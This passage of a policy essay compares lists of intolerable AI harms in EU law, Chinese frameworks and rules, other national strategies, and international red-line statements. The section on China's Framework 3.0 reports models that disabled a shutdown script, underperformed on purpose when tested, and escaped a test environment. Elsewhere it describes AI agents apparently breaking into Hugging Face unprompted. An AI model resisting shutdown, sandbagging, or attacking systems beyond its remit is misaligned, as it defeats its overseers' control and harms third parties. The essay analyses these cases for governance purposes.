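Almost none of these practices would meet a developer's threshold for catastrophe. Social scoring might never kill anyone, but the ban would apply even to a city council that scored a few hundred residents with simple software. European legislators objected to how such systems treat people, so they did not make mass casualties a condition of the ban.

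In July 2026 the EU added two more bans, which took effect on 2 December. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026), one ban prohibits selling or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers material depicting child sexual abuse.

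The bans apply most obviously to "nudifier" apps, which undress people in photographs. A general-purpose image generator can do the same thing without being designed for it. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's briefing, explains that the ban also covers such a system if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. The ban is therefore close to a red line in the strict sense for nudifier apps, but works more like an intolerable risk for general-purpose systems, which are legal if they have adequate safeguards.

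Legislators added these harms to the list quickly. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says that the European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include such a ban. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each put one forward in March 2026. Paul, Weiss also report that the Commission and regulators in Britain and Ireland opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images during this period. Legislators apparently responded to visible harm, whereas developers' threat models mostly start from harm that has not yet happened.

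EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the bans and bypassed the AI Act's existing procedure for reviewing the list, set out in Article 112. It also notes that companies may still export AI systems that are illegal inside the EU. Article 5 therefore reflects what Europeans will tolerate at home, and does less to protect people elsewhere.

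### A broad definition with a narrow opening

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also includes harm to rights. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes it in full. A systemic risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because AI models reach so many people or because they have actual or foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

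This much of the definition could also describe the Berkeley list. But the Act further requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Almost any serious harm can meet the test of effects, but this test of cause limits which ones qualify. A model that helps design a new pathogen clearly meets both tests. Discrimination in hiring clearly harms fundamental rights, but it may fail the test of cause because small models also discriminate, as human recruiters did long before AI.

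This requirement resembles the developers' interest in marginal risk and OpenAI's insistence that a harm be "net new". A strict reading of "specific" can narrow the EU's broad definition to something close to the developers' short list.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The Act left the details to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, and hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society contributed. The table compares three versions of the Code.

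| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Discrimination | Privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of human oversight, illegal discrimination | Compulsory, if large in scale and illegal | Signatories consider them when looking for additional risks |
| Third draft, March 2025 | CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control | "Potential consideration" | "Potential consideration" |
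| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four as in the third draft | Signatories must draw on it when compiling possible risks | Signatories must draw on them when compiling possible risks |

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included a category for large-scale, illegal discrimination. According to the draft, this might happen if organisations used a model widely for important automated decisions, or if developers built other products on the model and passed its discriminatory patterns on to many systems at once. The category excluded deliberate misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression.

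The drafters also said they chose the compulsory risks by considering whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, whether a model's developer could meaningfully assess it, and whether anyone had shown that assessment was possible. In December 2024 they evidently thought discrimination met these criteria well enough to include it.

The drafters removed it three months later, a month after the Berkeley paper had cited the second draft as a reason to broaden its own list. They wrote in the third draft that they had "sharpened" their list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the omitted risks serious but thought other rules would address them better. Those rules were the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which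 covers the largest technology companies.

After the change, a developer had to define an unacceptable level of risk for each compulsory category, but could choose whether to do so for other risks. It had to assess other risks only if it could reasonably foresee them and they were specific to high-impact capabilities. The drafters presented the shorter list as flexible, since developers could add risks later and the Code would not lock in "an inappropriately small set".

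Civil society groups objected within days. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, argues that the drafters required developers' critics to show both that a model is powerful enough to count as a systemic-risk model and that each harm comes from whatever makes that model more advanced than others. CDT considers the second requirement unnecessary because the most advanced models also tend to be the ones that the most other products depend on, so they can make an existing harm much bigger.

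CDT also argues that some discrimination would pass the drafters' test. It cites research on prejudice against African American English, which found that larger models could understand the dialect better but be more prejudiced against its speakers. This is useful evidence against the assumption that bias fades as models improve, but it is weaker as a legal argument because a bias that grows with scale may still be present in models well behind the frontier.

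CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission from late March, was signed by the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19, the 5Rights Foundation and others. It quotes the drafters as saying that they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by adopting a kind of framework that many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of the company frameworks the drafters had cited failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Existing company practice was a poor guide to what the law required if the law was meant to change that practice.

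Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also wrote to the Commission, together with a representative of the Spanish presidency of the Council. According to the joint letter, they said that systemic risks are significant because of their reach or foreseeable effects, and that the Code should not narrow the definition further. The CAIDP, a digital policy research group that took part in the drafting, also warned that the text was moving away from protecting fundamental rights.

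### What the objectors gained

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the final Code, kept the four compulsory risks from the third draft. It also requires signatories to consider risks to rights, which had previously been listed only for "potential consideration". Each signatory has to list the risks its model might pose, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, public mental health and the concentration of power. It then has to decide which are systemic and set criteria for accepting each of those.

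The drafters also made some smaller concessions. They added a model's reach to the features that can make a risk systemic, and they recognised that a model's capabilities could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". The compulsory category of harmful manipulation also mentions exploiting people because of protected characteristics, so it covers some discriminatory conduct.

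A risk still has to be specific to high-impact capabilities before it counts as systemic. In a statement published with the final text, the chairs called this requirement the core of the Act's definition and asked the Commission to say clearly that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They mentioned difficult trade-offs and legal constraints in the drafting but did not discuss discrimination.

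The drafters have the stronger argument about the wording, since the definition does say "specific", but their opponents have a good argument about what the legislators meant. CDT points out that Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of general-purpose models. Legislators probably wouldn't have mentioned them if they had thought that such harms could never qualify. The final Code is a reasonable compromise, but it gives developers a lot of discretion. A company can consider discrimination, conclude that its models' most advanced capabilities don't cause it, and stop there. OpenAI's compliance framework of May 2026 lists only the four compulsory categories.

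### Attention spread too thin

Developers say a long list leaves less attention for each risk. This is a fair concern, because for every systemic risk a company identifies, the Code requires it to write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, keep monitoring after release, and decide what level of risk is acceptable. A ninth or tenth category would mean another round of this work, and specialists in biological weapons can't simply switch to auditing loan decisions.

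The Berkeley paper accepts that companies must set priorities and suggests starting with the risks against which society has the fewest feasible defences. For instance, it would set a firm limit earlier for CBRN weapons than for cyberattacks, because physical defences usually take longer to build than software patches. By that standard, discrimination would probably rank lower, since a regulator can stop an unfair system after discovering it. Discrimination could still be on the list, with less demanding tests.

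Others made the same charge against the short list, saying that it misdirects attention. In *EU AI Act*, their comments on the third draft, staff at the AI platform Hugging Face criticised the choice of compulsory risks. They wanted companies to focus on "more immediate concerns" instead of trying to predict technology years ahead. A little over a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By then, autonomous cyberattacks were an immediate concern, and a list without them would have looked negligent.

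A broad list can also weaken the word "intolerable". One of the two Berkeley thresholds for toxicity is that a model "complies with requests for generating illegal toxic content". According to the paper, users could easily get round virtually all the guardrails of the time. If the threshold is taken literally, almost every model on the market had already crossed it. Regulators would have had to withdraw those models or admit that they would tolerate the risk. The EU's 2026 bans avoid this problem because they depend on whether the material is a reproducible outcome and whether the provider has taken reasonable precautions. Broad categories may need this kind of careful drafting more than narrow ones, because the harms are common and the worst cases are harder to separate from the rest.

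### Harms that are hard to measure

The objection that societal harms are hard to measure only partly applies to discrimination. Auditors can count how many people from each group receive a loan, whereas nobody can count past cases of a model permanently escaping human control. The Code's drafters also listed discrimination when they were explicitly considering whether developers could assess a risk, and they gave other reasons for later removing it.

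Raman and colleagues warn that the ratio between groups means little unless auditors also look at combinations of characteristics. For example, suppose a lender has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women among its applicants. It approves 70% of the Black men and the white women, but only 30% of the Black women and the white men. Men and women then have the same approval rate, 50%, and so do Black and white applicants. An auditor who checked only sex and race separately would find no disparity, even though the lender approves Black women at less than half the rate of Black men.

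The paper also notes that bias in a model doesn't always lead to discrimination, and that a developer may introduce a bias on purpose to correct an older one. A single score for the whole model could therefore mislead. The paper's threshold refers to "acceptable industry standards" without specifying which standards those are or who should write them, so it would allow as much bias as the industry accepts.

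The thresholds for other categories are worse. The paper's example of a more precise threshold for misinformation is an increased reach of "x%" and engagement above "y%", with neither number filled in. Its threshold for job losses would require a developer to predict, before release, how employers will use a model and how governments will respond. Economists might be able to make a rough estimate, but a laboratory test could not provide the answer. The job-loss threshold would make more sense as a trigger for government action than as a condition for releasing a model.

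The final Code makes some allowance for this. A company normally has to define measurable levels of risk in terms of what the model can do. For risks outside the four compulsory ones, it may use other criteria if such levels are unsuitable. The company must still decide what risk is acceptable, even where a precise number would be misleading.

### Developers and deployers

Discrimination is easiest to measure when somebody uses a model to make decisions about people. One objection is therefore that deployers, the organisations that put AI to use, should be responsible for such risks. A developer doesn't know who will apply for a job at a particular firm, and the firm may use the model badly in ways that no developer could foresee. The Code leaves discrimination to other laws for this reason.

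CDT reviewed those laws and found gaps in each. Suppose a software company builds a tool for screening job applications on top of a frontier model, and the model's training has biased it toward men. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the company must manage the risks to applicants' rights. But this duty covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by giving users adequate technical information. CDT argues that the duty wouldn't cover a bias inside the model, because redesigning the tool doesn't change the model. The Act's requirement to examine training data for bias doesn't help much either if another company trained the model.

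The other laws cover even less. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it covers a developer only if the developer also runs one of those. The Digital Markets Act applies to a few designated companies and doesn't require them to assess risks to rights. Under the GDPR, regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data, and the law is mainly about privacy.

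CDT is convincing about these last three laws but probably overstates the gap in the AI Act. The software company could make design decisions such as testing its tool with matched applications from men and women, adding a human check, or choosing a different model. But it would struggle to find the cause of the bias. CDT notes that the third draft required developers to share only minimal information about their training data with the companies building on their models.

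Scale is a better reason to give developers some of the responsibility. If a thousand employers use tools built on the same model, the same candidates may be rejected everywhere. Each employer sees only its own applicants, so a few odd rejections may look like chance. The developer is better placed than any one employer to test for a common cause. The second draft of the Code had recognised that a developer might sometimes be able to assess a risk without being able to reduce it. Under that approach, the developer would test for bias and report the results, and deployers would audit the decisions that affect people.

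The Berkeley paper divides the work similarly. It proposes that developers remain responsible for estimating the risk of single catastrophic events. For slower societal harms, researchers and civil society would assess the severity, governments would decide how much is acceptable, and developers would have to keep their models within those limits.

The case for leaving discrimination to deployers also depends on the rules for deployers being in force. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary of the July 2026 amendments, reports that the EU postponed the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. For now, the EU can enforce the rules that treat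 discrimination as something for developers to consider, but much of the law meant to address it better does not yet apply.

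## Lists set by each state's own priorities

Several governments think each state should choose its own list of intolerable AI harms based on its laws, its values and the dangers it faces, as the EU did with its bans. They think foreign companies and legislators should not make that choice for it.

China is the most prominent example. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it asks countries to respect each other's sovereignty and obey local law when they supply AI abroad, and opposes using AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs or social order. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, instead emphasized that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms when she spoke at a UN summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

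People who think each state should set its own list usually make two claims. The first is that countries face different dangers, so a single list would protect some of them badly. The second is that a state has the authority to decide what its people should be protected from, whether or not its dangers are unusual. Evidence can in principle settle the first claim. The second is about legitimacy, and a government that has the right to choose its own list may still choose a bad one.

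### China's safety framework

TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has published a safety framework each September since 2024, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into three classes:

- Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, such as a biased algorithm, poisoned training data or a model that deceives its testers.
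- Application risks arise when people use or misuse AI, for example in cyberattacks or in a robot that injures someone.
- Derivative risks are AI's wider effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and include the possibility that AI escapes human control.

Company frameworks start from how severe a harm is, whereas TC260 starts from where it originates, which makes its list much longer. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer (2025) counted nearly thirty risks in the 2025 version, including both inaccurate answers and weapons of mass destruction.

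China's framework also includes the catastrophic risks on Western lists. *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a summary of the first version by the law firm DLA Piper, lists the misuse of dual-use technologies and AI that becomes uncontrollable among the risks. Framework 2.0 went further, warning that extremists and terrorists might use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It proposed keeping sensitive material on these weapons out of training data. For loss of control, it suggested circuit breakers that people could use in extreme situations.

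Framework 3.0 is more concrete about loss of control because TC260 had more incidents to draw on. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, and broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last incident closely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face. In the preface, TC260 also mentions AI that improves itself and asks whether it could develop faster than people can predict and control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry researchers at Anthropic.

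Other entries have no counterpart on the Western company lists. One security risk in Framework 3.0 is that "individual countries" use export controls and technological monopolies to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. This clearly refers to the United States. For an American developer, the same export controls are its own government's policy, and some would call them a safety measure.

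The first version also included a risk to the "traditional social order". Sheehan and Singer quote TC260's concern that AI was changing traditional views on "employment, fertility, and education". This is an example of what Raman and colleagues called an unwelcome alteration of values, at least for a government worried about a falling birth rate. Framework 2.0 described the economic danger more clearly, as a possible sharp fall in demand for traditional labour. It also added the risks that people might lose the capacity for independent learning or become emotionally dependent on AI.

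TC260 also sees risks in both open and closed models. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, and its developer cannot fix every copy. With a closed model, the supplier alone sets the safety rules, and outsiders struggle to audit them. Western companies that sell closed models don't list the risks of closed models. Chinese developers release many open models, so TC260 has less reason to overlook those risks.

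Framework 2.0 introduced five risk levels, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A system's level depends on where people use it, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. These factors help a regulator decide which systems need the most attention, but they don't set a limit on harm or establish which risks are intolerable. Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". Framework 3.0 calls innovation and development the first priority, but also promises timely action against risks to the public, national security and human survival.

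The framework isn't binding either, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

### Content that generative AI services must prevent

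China's binding rules do set limits, and the firmest of them concern what a model writes. The government's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". A national standard, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has supported them since November 2025. It grew out of a TC260 technical document of February 2024, which divided 31 risks into five groups:

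- content that violates core socialist values, such as inciting people to subvert state power, harming the country's image, undermining national unity and social stability, or promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity;
- discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation or health;
- commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or revealing trade secrets;
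- violations of other people's rights, including their privacy, reputation and physical or mental health;
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in services with special safety needs, such as medical advice.

The 2024 document also included tests for these risks. A provider needed a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. TC260 evidently expected providers to make their models refuse too much, because it added a set of questions that a model should answer, including some on China's political system, history and culture, and allowed the model to refuse no more than 5% of them.

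A public service that could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the regulator. Regulators can therefore keep a model off the Chinese market because of its output about the Communist Party, whereas the framework's passages on biological weapons do not block a release by themselves. If an intolerable risk is one that stops a release, political content fits that definition better in China than some catastrophic risks do. Enforcement may be uneven, however. The Georgetown University centre that translated the standard thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

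Chinese regulators have kept adding rules for particular products. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, calls this a "small-incision" approach and reports that in 2026 China introduced or implemented rules on AI agents, companion services that imitate people, and the labelling of AI-generated content. No large Western developer's safety framework has a category for companionship.

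### What Chinese developers have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release (including by attacking them as a hostile user would), protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety practices, and study the risks of newer systems such as agents.

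Most of the Chinese commitments resemble those made in Seoul, but they include no promise to stop if safeguards fall short. They focus more on how a company should manage risks than on which risks it should refuse to take. More than a year later, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report by the state research academy CAICT, still described an urgent need for an overall framework to guide the industry.

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* of July 2025 is closer to a Western company's list. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote it with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It sets "red lines", defined as intolerable thresholds, and "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings. Developers can release a model below the yellow line, in the green zone, with routine monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Crossing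 a red line means suspending development or deployment.

The lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. When the laboratory tested leading models that July, it found that none had crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were good at changing people's minds. The laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

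Political content is not one of these categories, although the laboratory is part of the Chinese state's research system. Chinese specialists who worry about frontier models appear to have reached much the same short list as their American counterparts. This is good evidence for the Frontier Model Forum's claim that some risks are recognised across jurisdictions, but the Shanghai authors knew the Western frameworks well and had probably learned from them.

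| Harm | TC260's frameworks | Chinese rules on generated content | Shanghai framework | Western company lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | No separate category | Yes | Almost all |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No separate category | Yes | Most |
| Loss of control | Yes | No | Yes | Most |
| Discrimination | Yes | Yes | No red line | Few |
| Job losses | Yes | No | No red line | No |
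| Threats to state power and social stability | Yes, through content | Yes, in the first group | No red line | No |
| Foreign states cutting off chips and software | Yes | No | No red line | No |

### Four other sets of priorities

Governments with quite different political systems have also put things on their lists that developers leave out.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computation. It also covers "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. This includes systems that screen job applicants, decide on loans, help run the supply of drinking water or assess schoolchildren. A developer's framework would not mention assessing schoolchildren. The Act does not ban any of these uses but requires providers to manage the risks, explain the results and keep people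 in charge, so it identifies categories of concern without setting a point at which the risk becomes intolerable.

India has so far preferred guidance to a general AI law. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 favour innovation over restraint, other things being equal, and recommend assessing risk using evidence of harm in India. The guidelines mention loss of control and threats to national security. The EU uses "systemic risk" for dangers that come from the models themselves, but the Indian guidelines use it for disruption to the AI supply chain from market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation. Indian companies that depend on American chips and models have reason to worry about such disruption, whatever the models can do.

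Vietnam's AI law, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025, prohibits creating or spreading forged content that could seriously endanger national security or social order. Western companies test for manipulation, and many forbid deceptive deepfakes in their usage policies, but none has made social order a category in its framework.

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its member states endorsed in July 2024, treats AI mainly as a means of development. One of its concerns is that systems built elsewhere, from other people's data, could weaken African cultures, languages and indigenous knowledge. If schools and offices switch from Hausa to English because AI models work better in English, the damage to Hausa will be slow but may be irreversible, so it meets at least part of the Forum's test for a listed risk.

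Differences in societies' values explain only some of the differences among these four texts. India and the African Union are worried partly about their position in the market, and would probably worry less if they made their own chips and models. Lists based on a weak market position should change as that position does.

### Exclusion and dependence as risks

Poorer and smaller countries go further and argue that having too little AI, or too little control over it, is a grave danger. This was a central theme of the Special Summit on AI Safety that Barbados and the United Nations held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to the Chinese news agency report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global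 Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that year's UN General Assembly, compared with three in 2017.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said there that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. Countries' ability to deal with the risks varies enormously, and he warned against letting AI deepen global inequality. Mottley argued more specifically that a state that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its own people.

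Her point about weak capacity fits the ordinary idea of risk, which takes a society's preparedness into account. Suppose the same criminals use the same model to attack hospitals in Germany and in a small island state. Germany has a national cybersecurity agency and many other hospitals, while the island may have one main hospital and a few specialists. A risk that is tolerable in Germany may therefore be intolerable on the island.

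Dependence is a different danger because it can cause harm without any misuse. If a government runs its benefit payments on a foreign company's model, the company can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it, and a foreign government can order it to. Any of these could stop the payments. China and India have the same fear, though they have far more resources to deal with it. China's list includes an entry on supply cut-offs, and India's includes one on supply chains.

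Exclusion, meaning a lack of access to AI, is harder to treat as an intolerable risk. If farmers in one country have no AI to help them identify crop diseases, they lose a benefit, and perhaps the income or food it would have brought. But releasing a model doesn't cause this loss, and a threshold that stops releases would make it worse. Exclusion is better understood as a harm to weigh when deciding how strict the other thresholds should be. If a company in California delays a model for six months over biological weapons, a clinic in Malawi also has to wait, though it had no say in the decision. Releasing the weights would give the clinic more control, but it would also let anyone remove the safeguards.

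The summit responded mostly by asking for money and equipment. Its Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Shared processors would improve access and let more countries test models in their own languages, but they would do less to reduce dependence, since the chips and most of the leading models would still come from a few countries.

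Mottley said the participants, who wanted more AI, had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* attributes a call for such control to the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway. Guterres told states that no single model of managing AI risk suits everyone, but asked them to agree within a year on a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He also wanted comparable tests, common terms and shared lessons from serious incidents. Under this approach, states would share evidence about AI but still make many of the decisions themselves.

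China also accepts some common rules. Framework 3.0 calls for research into agreed norms on catastrophic risks and for a global framework with broad support. But China resists having others set the terms. When Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" in September 2026, an analyst at the research group Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms and called AI a "core sovereignty capability" (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

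### When the listed harm is dissent

The most serious objection to letting states choose which harms are intolerable is that a government can put opposition to itself on the list. China's rules already allow this. A chatbot that accurately described how the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 could fail a test for harming the country's image or undermining social stability, and Chinese chatbots generally refuse to discuss the subject. Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the "core driver" of China's binding AI regulation, with privacy, discrimination and jobs playing a supplementary role. Vietnam's prohibition is narrower because it concerns forged content, but the authorities still judge what is forged and what endangers social order.

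Defenders of national lists can reply that every list reflects the values of some authority. This is largely true. No electorate voted for the American companies' short lists, and the EU's ban on social scoring rests on a moral judgement too. Democracies also restrict speech. Germany criminalises Holocaust denial, and most people there regard the law as a reasonable response to the country's history, whereas the American constitution protects the same words. Someone who accepts Germany's right to make that choice can't object to China's list merely because it restricts speech or reflects the state's values.

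The reply shows that no list is neutral, but that is no reason to think all lists are equally justified. The Chinese content rules have at least two faults that a difference in values doesn't excuse.

Lists set by a state's own priorities are hard to challenge, because criticizing a category may be treated as an example of it. Europeans who disliked the drafts of the EU's Code of Practice objected in public and won some of what they wanted. A Chinese citizen who argued in public that the category of subversion was too broad might be accused of subversion. The government can then cite the lack of opposition as a sign that society shares its priorities, although nobody can tell how much opposition there would be if people could speak freely.

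The rules also differ in whom they protect. Almost everyone in China would want protection from an engineered virus, whether or not they support the Communist Party. A rule against harming the country's image mainly protects those in power, and it harms the people it silences. The tests don't correct for this, because the 90% and 95% figures measure how reliably a model complies, and no one has to show that an answer would hurt somebody.

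International law already offers a way to separate such cases without assuming that all countries share the same values. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict expression to protect national security, public order, health, morals or the rights of others, but only by law and only as far as necessary. A ban on instructions for making a nerve agent would easily meet this test, while a ban on harming the national image would be much harder to justify. Vietnam is a party to the covenant. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, so a Chinese critic cannot invoke it against the government as binding treaty law.

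The objection is a reason to judge a state's list one category at a time. It does not discredit what Chinese experts have written about pathogens or about models that resist shutdown, and China's rules on privacy and discrimination would be unremarkable in Europe. But it does make some of the terms states share less reassuring. Sheehan and Singer observe that, for the Chinese Communist Party, AI that escapes human control also escapes the party's control. A Chinese official and a European one could both promise to keep AI under human control, yet disagree about whether a chatbot that truthfully answers a question about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown is under control.

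## Red lines common to all countries

Governments that will never agree about chatbots and dissent might still agree on a few things nobody may do with AI. Supporters of the fourth view want these red lines to bind every country.

### Harms that cross borders

The best argument for common limits is that some harms spread beyond the country that tolerated them. A virus engineered in one city can reach other continents by air within days. If a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leak in one country, people elsewhere can copy them. An AI system that escapes its developer's control could run on rented computers abroad.

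Suppose ten countries each have developers who could cause an accident on the scale of a pandemic. Nine of them each keep the chance at 0.1% a year, while the tenth tolerates 5%. The chance of an accident somewhere is then about 5.9% a year. If the nine careful countries cut their own risk to zero, the total would fall only to 5%. These numbers are just an illustration, but whenever one country accepts far more risk than the rest, it accounts for most of the danger to everyone. That country also has little reason to lower its risk, because it keeps the profits of its AI industry while the whole world shares the harm.

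UN Secretary-General António Guterres objected to an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent" when he opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He also told delegates that "safety travels with the technology" when countries align on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*.

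This argument doesn't justify every red line that campaigners propose. A city that scores its residents' behaviour wrongs those residents, but it puts nobody in another country at risk. Someone who wants a worldwide ban on social scoring has to argue from universal human rights instead, and governments have disputed for decades what those rights require.

### What the red-line statements rule out

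The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. In March 2024 they issued a statement in Beijing whose signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. It has five red lines. No AI system should:

- be able to make copies of itself, or make itself more capable, unless people expressly agree to this and take part in it;
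- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or break the chemical or biological weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The last red line protects the other four, because tests can't be relied on if the model can deceive the people running them. To enforce the red lines, the signatories proposed that governments register large models and training runs, and that countries get access to world markets only if their rules pass an international audit.

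Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, and has more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates. Its organisers suggest examples, which are broader than the five Beijing red lines, but the call itself does not fix a list.

| Red line | Beijing statement, 2024 | Global Call's examples, 2025 | What it restricts |
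|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Capability |
| Copying or improving itself without human approval | Yes | Yes | Capability |
| Dangerous cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Capability in Beijing; uncontrolled release in the Global Call |
| Misleading designers or regulators about the other lines | Yes | No | Capability |
| Unduly seeking power | Yes | No | Behaviour |
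| Systems that people cannot shut down | No | Yes | Capability |
| AI control of nuclear launch | No | Yes | Use |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | No | Yes | Use |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | No | Yes | Use |
| AI that passes itself off as human | No | Yes | Use |

In September 2026 AI Safety Connect, which convenes diplomats and researchers, issued a statement with other civil society groups on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI that then does the same. This is the only subject in all three texts, though both of the longer lists include weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The cross-border argument supports these recurring items best, and they closely match the developers' short list. This overlap partly supports the Frontier Model Forum's claim that the risks it lists are recognised across jurisdictions, though the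 signatories were mostly scientists and campaigners, not governments.

A red line can restrict a use, a behaviour or a capability, and the choice affects who can break it and when. For example, if a rule on self-copying restricts use, a person breaks it by telling a model to copy itself. If it restricts behaviour, nobody has broken it until a model copies itself. A rule on capability is the strictest, because a developer breaks it by building a model that could copy itself, even if the model never does.

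Rules on use are the easiest to write into ordinary law, but they don't help much against a model that acts without instructions. Rules on capability would catch the danger earlier, if everyone agrees on what "able" means. For example, a model may have the skill to copy itself but run on a sealed computer it cannot get out of. The Beijing wording would probably forbid this model if "able" refers to skill alone, but permit it if safeguards are also taken into account.

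The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case. OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, apparently without anyone telling them to, which comes close to the Beijing line on cyberattacks. But the Beijing statement doesn't specify how much damage counts as serious, so even its signatories might disagree about whether the agents crossed the line.

### What governments have written down

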